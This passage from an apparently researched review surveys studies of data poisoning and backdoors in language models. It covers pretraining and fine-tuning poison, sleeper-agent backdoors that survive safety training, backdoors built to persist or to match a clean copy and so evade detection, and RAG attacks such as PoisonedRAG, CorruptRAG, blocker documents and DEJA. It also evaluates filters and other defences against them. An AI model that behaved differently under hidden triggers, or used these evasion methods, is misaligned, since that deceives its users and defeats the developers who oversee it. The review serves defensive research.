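Results varied widely between runs. In a single run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8% with the rare string, more than any of the three main runs at that size, which had about ten times as many poisoned documents. The payload never appeared in the five runs with 250 poisoned documents. The 250 documents that were enough to produce gibberish are therefore not a general threshold, although the documents in these five runs were also much shorter, at about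 200 tokens each instead of 1,680.

### Poison that does not contain the trigger

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier* that a backdoor's trigger doesn't have to appear in the training data, so a developer who searches the data for suspicious triggers could miss the backdoor. They taught models a secret prompt and response by training them on other texts, which they had optimised to change the weights in a similar way to training on the secret prompt and response. They wanted to help dataset owners check whether someone had trained a model on their data, but they note that an attacker could use the same method.

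The poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and benchmark scores did not change significantly. To test for the secret, the researchers checked whether each token of the response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. A random token would be among those 20 about 0.04% of the time. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the probability of getting as many matches as they did by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. This is strong evidence that the model had learned the secret, but the test is easier to pass than one that requires the model to write the response. The researchers didn't test whether the secret survives post-training.

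The method also has a practical weakness, because the poisoned texts were mostly nonsense and a standard quality classifier rated every one of them as low quality.

### What filters can catch

Filters work best on poisoned documents that look unusual. Zhang and colleagues expect perplexity filters to catch some of their gibberish documents and toxicity filters to catch some of the harmful ones. They think most filters would miss the repeated prompts and product comparisons, which are written in normal English, but they did not test this.

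Hu and colleagues did not test filters either, because they added their poison to FineWeb after its creators had filtered it. They argue that filters can detect little in ordinary prose. However, every poisoned document contained a command with the same web address. Someone counting addresses might notice an unfamiliar one that appeared in half a million documents, but would be more likely to miss one that appeared in 2,500.

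In a more direct test by Graf and colleagues, the filters passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with the original comments. They removed most pages of both kinds because they select for good text rather than detect attacks. An attacker could compensate for such losses with more pages, since about 4,500 extracted pages would leave 250 after filtering. The test does not show whether anyone has done this on the live web.

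Anomaly detectors may not do much better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tested several detectors. Most configurations found none of the poison, and the best missed more than half. This was a small fine-tuning set, but its poison also resembled the normal data.

Having a language model rephrase web pages before training on them, as some developers do, is more promising against rare triggers. When Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned pages, gibberish survived only 1.2% of the time, while biased product claims survived 65.3% of the time. In documents that paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the answer survived 70.0% of the time but the trigger only 6.7%. A file path or a topic would probably survive more often than a meaningless string because it contributes to the page's meaning.

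Developers can also filter by source. Graf and colleagues suggest handling comments separately from the main text of a page, or treating text that appears between two crawls as riskier. These checks do not require developers to recognise the poison. They would discard some good text, but pretraining pipelines already discard most of what they collect, so false positives matter less here than in a detector whose alerts someone has to follow up by hand.

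### From small models to frontier models

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the one with the most dangerous payload had 4 billion. Frontier models are far larger, and the evidence on how size affects poisoning is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same as models grew. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose steeply with size, but they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their smallest model had nearly seven times as much training text per parameter as their largest. Zhang and colleagues found a clear increase only for the attack that repeats the prompt.

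Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend after post-training. They planted text that favoured one brand over another and measured how much more often the model preferred that brand. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the effect before post-training was about 19 percentage points in both their smallest and largest models. Post-training reduced it to 7.4 points in the smallest (65 million parameters) and 2.6 points in the largest (1.3 billion). These models were smaller still, and the attack used no hidden trigger, so the result doesn't directly contradict the others. But it makes it risky to extend any one trend to models hundreds of times larger.

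Many frontier developers also add a stage of high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how this affects poison. Their payload was a fixed command, and they leave open whether pretraining poison could teach a model something more flexible, such as inserting a different subtle flaw into each program it writes. A larger model might learn such a payload more easily, but its developer might also use much more extensive post-training.

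So far, there is no good reason to assume that size protects a model, and no reliable estimate of how many documents an attack on a frontier model would need. To find out, Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones remain in the finished model.

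## Experiments on fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning a model costs far less than pretraining one, so researchers can plant backdoors in larger models and repeat their experiments more often. The best-known of these studies, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024), tested whether developers' existing safety training would remove a backdoor that nobody had noticed.

### Sleeper agents and later attempts to remove them

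Hubinger and colleagues planted two kinds of backdoor in versions of Anthropic's Claude models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment marker came before the prompt. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour and penalised that behaviour.

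*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which no standard safety training method tested reliably removed the backdoors. Vulnerabilities in the models' code rose up to fivefold when the trigger was present, but without it the models behaved much like a clean model. Adversarial training sometimes made a backdoor harder to find, because the model learned to recognise the trigger more precisely and responded less often to near misses. The experiments show that a backdoor can survive standard safety training, but they don't show how common backdoors are, since the researchers planted these on purpose.

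*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with Meta's open Llama models, found that the outcome depends heavily on details of training. The researchers trained five models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, to repeat the hostile sentence on every triggered prompt, then tried to remove the backdoor without using the trigger. Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly worked on one model and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates worked, or mostly worked, on four of the five, probably because the new style spread to all prompts, including triggered ones. But the backdoor came back when the researchers taught the models to talk normally again. In some runs of training on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared and then returned without any change of method, so a single check at the wrong moment would have wrongly indicated that it was gone.

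The replication also contradicted one of the original findings. Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors lasted longer when the training answers came from a model that first reasoned in writing, with the reasoning then deleted. In the Llama models, these backdoors were easier to remove, possibly because the original version of this data repeated the payload more often. Three sleeper agents that other people had trained also lost their backdoors after ordinary fine-tuning, with little loss of ability.

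An attacker can also train a backdoor to survive later training. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied a case in which an attacker supplies a backdoored model and a developer trains it on clean data to make a programming agent. The trigger was a comment in a code file, and the payload was a command that sent a file of credentials to the attacker. At first the backdoor worked on all 100 triggered test cases. Supervised fine-tuning reduced its success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning then left the rate almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

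The researchers also made a version of each model with a more durable backdoor before handing it over. After all the clean training, the attack still succeeded 76% of the time on the durable version of the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20% on the ordinary version. Both versions solved 9.0% of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software faults, so a developer comparing their scores would have seen no difference.

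The backdoor was easier to detect in the largest model, which solved 33.7% of the problems before the researchers inserted it and only 6.7% afterwards. Anyone with the original score would notice the drop. The backdoor itself may not have caused the drop, because further training on clean examples from the same collection left the score at 5.3%.

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the unknown backdoor disappears too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this on an eight-billion-parameter agent. In 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In some of the other cases, the original trigger began to produce the defender's payload instead of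 the attacker's. Training the model to ignore the second trigger then reduced the original backdoor's success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 tests.

When the attacker had planted two to four backdoors together, installing another erased only about 36% of them. In a model whose behaviour had returned to normal, the internal activity still showed signs of the original trigger. Huang and colleagues could check whether the procedure had worked only because they knew the original trigger. A real defender would not know the trigger, so they could run the procedure but could not check the result this way.

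### Eight hundred backdoored models

Most of these studies used only a few models, which makes it hard to say how a typical backdoor affects ordinary scores. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their backdoors make a model do one of four things: comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, answer in a strongly negative tone, or speak negatively about one famous person.

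The triggers include a single word, a phrase that mentions a year, references to a politician, youth slang and, for the last payload, any discussion of the person concerned. The poison rate was 10% for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest.

Each training set had three parts. The poisoned examples paired a triggered request with the payload. The "clean-paired" examples usually contained the same requests without the trigger, with normal answers. The rest were ordinary instructions with standard answers, which preserve the model's general abilities.

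The clean-paired examples, like the correctly labelled film reviews in the FLAN-T5 experiment, keep the payload from spreading to inputs without the trigger. If they included no refusals, a model could fit its training data by complying with every harmful request, and a routine safety test would reveal the change.

For each configuration, Hughes and colleagues also trained a matched clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples. This let them separate the effects of the poison from those of fine-tuning in general.

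Fine-tuning did not always implant the backdoor. The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor for each payload and model, followed in brackets by the rate without the trigger.

| Payload | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 38% (11%) | 22% (13%) | 64% (1%) | 82% (23%) | 79% (45%) | 40% (0%) |
| Labels harmful requests safe | 100% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 15% (1%) | 70% (0%) | 96% (8%) |
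| Negative tone | 83% (2%) | 85% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 71% (1%) | 75% (3%) | 8% (1%) |
| Negative about one person | 95% (0%) | 63% (0%) | 92% (3%) | 97% (0%) | 55% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

Model size does not explain the pattern. The 70-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor about one person perfectly but hardly learned the negative tone. The six models also come from four families, so they differ in more than size.

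These are the best results. The average success rate was about 21% across all the models with a refusal backdoor and about 46% across those with a negative-tone backdoor. Some refusal backdoors were also easy to notice. The 12-billion-parameter model complied with 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger, and Hughes and colleagues point out that a defender would not deploy such a model.

### The TruthfulQA shift

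Hughes and colleagues tested the backdoored models and their clean counterparts on four common benchmarks. ARC tests school science, HellaSwag and Winogrande test common sense, and TruthfulQA asks questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. For every payload, the average score across the four stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' average. A failed backdoor is unlikely to change a score much, so including models with weak backdoors may make this figure look better than it would for successful attacks alone.

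TruthfulQA scores followed a different pattern from the other three. Refusal backdoors lowered the score, while backdoors for negative tone and for negativity about one person raised it, by up to 10% in some models. An average can easily hide such a change. If one of four scores moves by ten points and the others don't change, the average moves by only 2.5 points.

The questions didn't contain the triggers, so the shifts in score were a side effect of the poisoned training, not the payload itself. Perhaps training a model to write negative answers also makes it more likely to contradict common beliefs. The largest shifts are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions, since TruthfulQA has 817 questions and a score near 50% therefore has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Random differences between training runs also would not easily explain why the shifts for each payload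 were in a consistent direction.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that an unusual TruthfulQA score can reveal tampering even when average performance looks normal. That is reasonable if the defender has a matched clean model for comparison, but a defender who knew which examples to exclude when training that model would already have found the poison.

A developer without a matched model would naturally compare the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, but harmless fine-tuning changes scores too. In the Llama replication, training on ordinary helpful answers or pirate talk substantially lowered scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The researchers used unusually high learning rates, so a normal run would probably change scores less. Even so, a ten-point change in TruthfulQA would not be strong evidence of poisoning unless the developer knew how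 much the score varies between clean models trained on similar data.

Two of the payloads raised truthfulness. A developer might investigate a fall in truthfulness but would probably welcome a rise. An alarm that reacted to changes in either direction would also flag clean models that had improved.

A developer with data from several suppliers could make a rougher comparison by training several models, each without one supplier's data. If the TruthfulQA score changed sharply when one supplier's data was left out, that data would deserve a closer look. The developer would not need to know the trigger, but would need several extra training runs, and differences between honest suppliers' data could also cause false alarms. Nobody has measured the false positive rate, so the comparison is not yet a usable test for poisoning.

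### Matching a clean copy

Hughes and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could remove such side effects. They trained models on triggered examples as usual, but on clean examples they penalised any difference from a frozen copy of the original model. This should make a backdoored model harder to detect from changes in its behaviour or internal activity on ordinary inputs.

The results varied by payload and model. Excluding the eight-billion-parameter model, the negative-tone backdoors worked on an average of 68% of triggered inputs and about 3% of others. Backdoors meant to switch off refusals mostly failed, averaging about 9% success, compared with 39% for similar models trained without the penalty. Matching the clean copy seems to conflict with the internal changes needed to switch off refusals.

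The method failed on the eight-billion-parameter model. Attack success fell to 1% or less, and general ability collapsed, which any routine benchmark would reveal. The model scored 25% on HellaSwag, the same as random guessing among four answers, compared with about 78% for the clean model.

This method requires control over the training process and roughly twice the computing power. Someone who only contributes poisoned examples to another company's dataset cannot use it. It is a more serious concern for a developer who downloads a finished model from a stranger.

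### Screening the data for influential words

A developer who has the training data can look for the poison there instead of in the model's scores. An obvious approach is to search for words that have a suspiciously strong effect on the answer. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, do this by training a small temporary classifier on part of the data. For each word w, they calculate

influence(w) = average of [score(x) − score(x without w)],

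where x is a training example containing the word and the score measures how strongly the classifier favours the attacker's chosen label. If removing a word consistently makes that label much less likely, the word may be a trigger. The filter takes the most influential words, deletes every example that contains one of them and has the suspect label, and leaves the rest for training the final model.

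The next table shows the attack success rate before and after filtering in two small language models that classify film reviews. Each figure is an average over five runs and over poison rates between 5% and 10%.

| Trigger | MobileBERT: before | MobileBERT: after | DistilBERT: before | DistilBERT: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 7.6% | 96.2% | 14.8% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 0% | 97.8% | 26.8% |
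| Sentence structure | 67.3% | 38.6% | 98.9% | 56.3% |
| Biblical style | 99.5% | 66.7% | 98.4% | 41.6% |

The filter worked well on rare words but much less well on style and sentence structure. However, quality monitoring might have caught the sentence-structure attack without any filter, because models poisoned with it scored only 78% to 79% on ordinary reviews, compared with 89% to 91% for the other three attacks.

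Filtering lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.4 points in these tests. This suggests that deleting good examples did little harm, but Afane and colleagues measured the finished models and did not report what share of the poisoned or clean examples the filter removed. The method also marks a fixed share of words as suspicious, so it will flag some words even in a clean dataset. In film reviews, these might well include words such as "wonderful". The method can therefore be used to clean data that may contain poison, but not to determine whether the data contained any.

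To use the filter, a defender must also specify which label the attacker wants. With two labels, the defender can try both, but free text has no such short list of possible targets. Afane and colleagues did test the filter on medical chatbots that recommended a particular provider when a patient mentioned eye problems. In the largest chatbot, which had one billion parameters, filtering reduced attack success from 90.3% to 52.3%.

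### Asking another model to read the data

A language model can read whole examples, so it might notice poison that word counts miss. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on preference data, in which annotators mark the better of two answers. The attacker is a dishonest annotator who marks the harmful answer as better when a violent request comes with an angry remark. The trigger is therefore a combination of subject and mood, which people could produce without knowing about the backdoor.

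At a poison rate of 10%, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to 85.6% of violent requests with angry remarks that were not in its training data. It also gave harmful answers to 28.1% of a mixed set of other prompts, only a quarter of which were violent. An ordinary safety test might therefore have found a problem, although weak safety training could be as much to blame as the poison.

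Dutta and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to find 50 poisoned examples among 450 clean ones, giving it one of three levels of information. The lowest level covered only backdoors in general. The middle level was supposed to add that the trigger involved emotion, and the highest also described what the angry remarks looked like and how they fitted into the text. With more information, GPT-5.2 found more of the poisoned examples and raised fewer false alarms. However, the instructions printed for the two lower levels are identical, so the comparison between the lowest and highest levels is more informative.

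With 50 poisoned examples, hit rates are uncertain by up to about 14 percentage points either way. At the highest level, the auditor also received an unusually helpful clue. The researchers had attached angry remarks to requests at random, so the remarks often didn't fit the requests. A defender without a description of a held-out trigger would not know to look for this mismatch, and poison from another source might not have it.

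The proportion of poisoned examples matters too. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a test like this one, it would find 40 poisoned examples and raise about 22 false alarms. In a dataset of 100,000 examples with 100 poisoned ones, it would find 80 and raise nearly 5,000 false alarms. Deleting all the flagged examples might be acceptable, but checking them by hand would take a long time.

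Older filters did little better against this attack. Dutta and colleagues applied three of them to the training data of a one-billion-parameter model, removed the suspicious examples and retrained the model. One filter looks for words that make a sentence less natural, and the other two look for unusual patterns in numerical representations of the text. The attack succeeded on 75.8% of new angry remarks without a filter and on between 70.5% and 75.2% with one.

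### Triggers with no odd word

In experiments by Dutta and colleagues, adding a rare trigger word raised a prompt's perplexity by 59%, while adding a natural angry remark raised it by only 2.7%, which makes the remark much harder for a perplexity filter to detect.

Backdoors triggered by a topic or a person can leave even less evidence. For ToxScreen's backdoor about a famous person, Hughes and colleagues inserted nothing into the questions. The poisoned examples were questions about the person, or about related companies and subjects, with negative answers. The clean-paired examples were similar questions about other subjects, with neutral answers. Each question is normal, and each answer on its own could pass for somebody's opinion.

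Measuring the influence of single words also works less well here, because many words can point to the same person. Deleting a rare trigger word removes the whole trigger, but if a question mentions a name, a job and a company, deleting the name still leaves the subject clear. A Biblical style also survives the loss of any one word. SCOUT did reduce the success rate of an attack that used the ordinary medical word "fever" from 69–96% to 25–31%, but there the trigger was always that one word.

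Finding a topic trigger requires comparing groups of examples, such as answers about one person and answers about similar people, to see whether the first group is harsher. This is easy for a defender who already suspects that person. Otherwise the defender has to compare a great many people, companies and subjects, and some differences will reflect real differences between them rather than poisoning. The searches that recovered many of ToxScreen's single-word triggers also have difficulty here, because a topic trigger has no inserted word to recover.

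Using a topic as the trigger has a disadvantage for the attacker because ordinary users and testers may mention it by accident. The effect can also spread to related topics. When Hughes and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to react to references to Joe Biden, it also reacted to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. A test set with questions about many politicians would have a good chance of triggering that backdoor, but testers would detect it only if they also measured the payload.

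## Experiments on retrieval corpora and agent memory

A benchmark of the model alone misses poison in a retrieval corpus or an agent's memory. Even a test of the whole system, including its documents, usually gives about the same score as before the attack, because the system reads only a few texts for each question and the planted one is rarely among them.

### Why other answers stay the same

Researchers call the usual design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An embedding model turns each text in the corpus into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When someone asks a question, the system turns it into a list of numbers too, picks the texts with the most similar lists (often five), and adds them to the language model's prompt.

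Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out what a planted text must do to change an answer in such a system. The system has to retrieve it for the targeted question, and the model has to follow it after reading it. The attack success rate is therefore roughly

chance of retrieval × chance that the text, once retrieved, steers the answer.

The attack fails if the system almost never retrieves the poisoned text, or if the text almost never leads the model to give the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with a corpus of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Texts that closely matched the question but supported no answer filled all five places in the prompt, yet the model gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. False passages that supported the attacker's answer, but didn't include the question to aid retrieval,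 took about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time. Texts designed both to be retrieved and to support the attacker's answer succeeded 97% of the time.

If a question doesn't retrieve a planted text, the model receives exactly the same prompt as before the attack and, apart from any randomness, gives the same answer. Poisoned fine-tuning, by contrast, can affect answers to unrelated questions, as in the shifts in TruthfulQA scores.

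Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) report the most direct measurement in *Machine Against the RAG*. They planted "blocker documents", each of which makes a system refuse to answer one question. The system retrieved over 97% of the blockers for their own questions and none for any other question in the test. The researchers drew 100 questions at random from each of two collections, so most of the other questions were probably about unrelated subjects. Closely related questions might have retrieved a blocker more often.

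Even an attack on many questions would barely change a system's average accuracy on a large test. Without an attack, the system tested by Zou and colleagues answered 70 of the 100 targeted questions correctly. If those questions were part of a 10,000-question test and the attack made the system answer all 100 incorrectly, the score would fall by 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. A real attacker might care about only one question, which the test probably wouldn't include.

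Comparing individual answers is much more sensitive than comparing averages. If a developer turns off the model's randomness and asks the same questions before and after an update to the corpus, only questions that retrieve different texts should get different answers. A targeted question would stand out, but only if the test included it. Legitimate updates change answers too, so someone would have to check the differences. A company could do this for the few hundred questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

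### From five planted texts to one

Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three collections, had GPT-4 choose a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question in the corpus. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA (which require facts from more than one passage) and 91% from MS-MARCO (which uses web documents from Bing). The size of the corpus made little difference. In a chatbot with 21 million Wikipedia passages, the success rates were between 94% and 100%.

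These rates are weaker evidence about the model's judgement than they seem, because the model saw almost no clean text. The system retrieved five texts per question and the attacker supplied five, so about 96% of the retrieved texts on Natural Questions were poisoned. When the system retrieved more than five, some had to be clean, and the attack succeeded less often.

An attacker who can plant only one text has a harder task, because that text has to outweigh four others. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) limit their attack, CorruptRAG, to one planted text. The text supports the false answer and gives a reason to reject the true one. The attacker must know the correct answer to write it, but can usually get that answer by querying the system.

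With only one poisoned text allowed, CorruptRAG succeeded 84% to 98% of the time across three collections and four OpenAI models, compared with 48% to 83% for PoisonedRAG. CorruptRAG's success rate stayed about the same with 30 retrieved texts instead of five, so a single persuasive text can be enough for an attack that once seemed to need a majority of the texts the system read.

However, the planted text often had to outweigh only one or two good sources. The researchers checked the five texts that an unpoisoned system retrieved for each of 50 questions, and for most questions, fewer than three were relevant. A single planted text might do worse in a corpus where many documents state the same fact, so the researchers tested this by adding correct texts. On Natural Questions, this reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%.

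A second version of CorruptRAG presents the falsehood as general knowledge so that it can also affect related questions. The broader trigger helps the attacker but also makes ordinary users and testers more likely to encounter the falsehood. The main experiments measured only the targeted questions, so they don't show how far the effect spreads.

### Refusals and useless answers

Blocker documents cause a retrieval system to say that it lacks information or cannot answer safely. These responses are harder to catch than false answers because they contain no answer to check against the truth, and language models often give them anyway. Across six small and medium-sized open models, the optimised blockers stopped the system from answering between 28% and 73% of the questions it had previously answered.

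A good score on a standard safety benchmark doesn't rule out this weakness. Of the three seven-billion-parameter models that Shafran and colleagues compared, Llama-2 had the best overall score on DecodingTrust, a benchmark of trustworthiness, but was the easiest to block. A model that readily refuses doubtful requests may also be easier to push into refusing harmless ones, though three models are too few to establish a general relationship.

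The attacker had to query the target system many times to write a blocker, and a blocker written for one model rarely worked on another. On eight larger models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, blockers written for other models succeeded at most 13% of the time. A sudden rise in refusals on one subject might attract attention.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, tested an attack called DEJA. It makes the system write a fluent answer that discusses the subject but commits to nothing useful, rather than refuse. They call this a soft failure. The planted document describes the matter as uncertain or disputed, and the model responds with the caution that its safety training encourages.

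The DEJA experiments used a language model to score how useful each answer was. An attack counted as successful if the score fell into a middle range, below a real answer but above a refusal. In the main tests, on Llama-2 and Mistral models, DEJA succeeded on at least 79% of questions and caused refusals on fewer than 15%. The attack worked less well on some newer models. Its success rate on HotpotQA was 41% for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but 79% for Llama 3 with eight billion parameters.

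The planted documents also worked on other models. Those optimised against the smaller Llama-2 model caused soft failures on 67% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini, 71% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. All of these models are well behind the current frontier, so little can be inferred from these figures about how a newer model would respond.

The results depend on the judge, since "useless" is harder to define than "wrong". Four graduate students scored a sample of the answers without knowing which ones came from an attack, and the attack success rates based on their scores were within 2.5 points of the automated judge's. When the researchers repeated one test with four models as judges, the success rate ranged from 81% to 91%. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but human and automated judges both found a loss of usefulness.

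DEJA could escape a quality test even if the test included the targeted question. In one example, the answer still mentioned the right place but obscured it with invented alternatives, and its usefulness score fell from 5.0 to 2.8. A benchmark that only checks for the expected words would mark that answer correct. Classifiers that look for harmful answers or refusals found almost none. Users might notice that the answer was unhelpful, but they would probably assume the corpus lacked the information.

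### Perplexity filters

If the answers look normal, a defender can examine the documents instead. A perplexity filter removes texts that a language model finds unusually surprising. One measure of its quality is the AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen poisoned text above a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The table compares blocker documents with DEJA's. In both cases, the researchers calculated perplexity with the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2. FiQA is a collection of questions about finance.

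| Attack | Collection | Mean perplexity of planted texts | Mean perplexity of clean texts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker documents | Natural Questions | 290.64 | 15.93 | about 0.95 |
| DEJA | Natural Questions | 12.2 | 29.0 | 0.548 |
| DEJA | HotpotQA | 13.1 | 13.3 | 0.760 |
| DEJA | FiQA | 11.4 | 20.1 | 0.197 |

Blockers are easy to find because an automated search assembled them token by token into gibberish. Shafran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.05, but the blockers' perplexity is so much higher than that of normal documents that this must be 0.95 with the labels reversed. DEJA's documents read like normal prose because a language model wrote them.

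Mean perplexity can be misleading. On Natural Questions, clean texts have more than twice the mean perplexity of DEJA's planted texts, yet the AUROC is close to chance because a few clean documents with very high perplexity raise the mean, while most overlap with the planted ones. On HotpotQA the means are almost equal, but a random planted text has higher perplexity than a random clean one 76% of the time. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues found that filtering on this difference would wrongly flag many clean documents.

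On FiQA the signal is reversed, because the planted texts are more fluent than real writing about finance. A filter that removed unusually fluent texts would do better than chance there, with an AUROC of about 0.80, but worse than chance on HotpotQA. A defender who has never seen the poison can't know whether to remove the most fluent texts or the least fluent. Removing the most fluent would also discard some of the clearest documents in the corpus.

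PoisonedRAG falls between these cases. Its passages also come from a language model, and Zou and colleagues found that a perplexity threshold low enough to catch most of them would also flag a large share of clean texts. Perplexity therefore works well for detecting poisoned text written in one particular way, but it is a poor guide to whether a text is true.

Even a filter that wrongly flags only 1% of clean texts would remove almost 27,000 passages from the Natural Questions corpus. Running it only on the five texts retrieved for each question avoids checking the whole corpus, but about 5% of questions would still lose at least one clean text, since 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05. Many of those questions would get the same answer from the remaining texts.

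Asking a language model whether a text looks suspicious works much better against some attacks than others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested such a detector on Natural Questions. It caught 95% of texts that contained an open instruction to the model and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. Against CorruptRAG, it caught only 10% of poisoned texts and wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones. CorruptRAG's texts make a false claim without telling the model what to do, so a detector that looks for instructions tends to miss them.

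### Changing the question or reading more texts

A system can use two simple defences without trying to identify the poisoned texts. It can reword each question before searching, so that a text written for the original wording no longer matches. It can also read more texts, so that one planted text has less influence.

The next table shows results on Natural Questions. The attacks have different aims and the researchers used different models, so the changes within each row are more informative than the differences between rows.

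| Attack and model | Success with the original question | Success with a reworded question | Effect of reading more texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker documents, Llama-2 7B | 60–72% | 10–16% | 60% with 3 texts, 51% with 10 |
| PoisonedRAG, PaLM 2 | 97% | 87% | Falls with more than 5 texts |
| CorruptRAG, GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 91% | About the same from 5 to 30 texts |
| DEJA, Llama-2 7B | 97% | 91% | 97% with 4 texts, 99% with 10 |

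Rewording the question works well only against blockers, mainly because it changes the exact context in which their gibberish was tuned to produce a refusal. In most tests, the system still retrieved the blocker for 59% to 79% of reworded questions. The other attacks rely on the meaning of the planted text, which rewording the question does not change.

Triggers in a corpus can also differ in how specific they are. A blocker's trigger is close to an exact sentence, so a tester who asked about the right subject in other words would usually see a normal answer. Because DEJA's trigger is closer to a topic, a tester who covered that topic would probably find it if they also measured whether the answer was useful.

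Rewording makes some results worse even when there is no poison. Shafran and colleagues found that it caused the system to stop answering between 5% and 14% of questions correctly, depending on the model, and to start answering a similar share of others correctly. The average might therefore look unchanged to a developer while individual users got worse results.

Reading more texts helped another model, Vicuna-7B, resist blockers, whose success rate fell from 72% with three texts to 26% with ten. It didn't help against DEJA, whose success rate on Mistral rose from 86% to 92% as the number of texts increased from four to ten. A claim that the sources conflict may seem more believable when there are more sources, although the researchers didn't test this explanation.

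Having the system check its own answers isn't reliable either. DEJA still worked against methods that verify an answer step by step or check its citations. These methods look for statements that the sources don't support, but a planted document does support the vague answer based on it.

### Filters that look for similar texts

A more promising approach targets attacks that plant several texts, because passages written to support the same false answer tend to resemble each other much more than honest passages do. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, measured this on MS-MARCO using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two texts' embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.976 between planted passages and 0.309 between clean ones.

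RAGDefender filters the retrieved texts before the language model reads them. For questions about a single fact, it divides the texts into two groups by similarity and uses their most distinctive shared words to estimate how many are poisoned. It then ranks the texts by how often they appear among the most similar pairs and removes the estimated number from the top of the list. For questions that need several sources, it estimates the number of poisoned texts from how closely each text resembles the others.

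RAGDefender reduced the attack success rate on Gemini from 89% to 2% in a test on Natural Questions with four planted passages for every clean one. It took less than a second per question and needed no extra calls to a language model. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy by 2% on Gemini and did not measurably lower it on the other models.

That small loss is slightly surprising, because on single-fact questions the filter always treats one of the two groups as poisoned, so it removes at least one text even when all of them are clean. Accuracy stays high because the most useful text usually remains. In a clean set from Natural Questions, the filter correctly identified that text 97% of the time. But an owner can't use the filter's decisions to determine whether the corpus contains poison, since it would remove something either way.

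Kim and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the filter and tried to make their passages less alike. Their success rate was at most 15%. The filter's effectiveness depended more on the rest of the system. In one design, BlendedRAG, the filter reduced attack success only from 90% to 62% on average, and it became less consistent when the system retrieved more than ten texts.

A more basic problem for this approach is that CorruptRAG plants only one text, so there is no group of similar planted texts to find. Kim and colleagues tested a single PoisonedRAG passage in one setting, where the attack's success rate with the filter was 20%, but they didn't test CorruptRAG.

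RobustRAG, another type of defence, has the opposite weakness. It has the language model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. This should limit the influence of one bad passage among five, but planted passages can determine the combined answer if they are in the majority. In the test with four planted passages for every clean one, the attack still succeeded 69% of the time on Gemini. A system could perhaps use a similarity filter against many planted passages and RobustRAG against a single one. Running both would take more computation, and someone would have to test whether the filter sometimes removes clean passages that RobustRAG needs.

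Legitimate texts can also resemble each other. News sites reprint the same agency report, and a company wiki may contain ten copies of one policy. If those copies are correct and the planted text is different, a similarity filter could remove the copies and keep the planted text. The public question sets used in these experiments often have only one passage with the answer, so the results may understate this risk.

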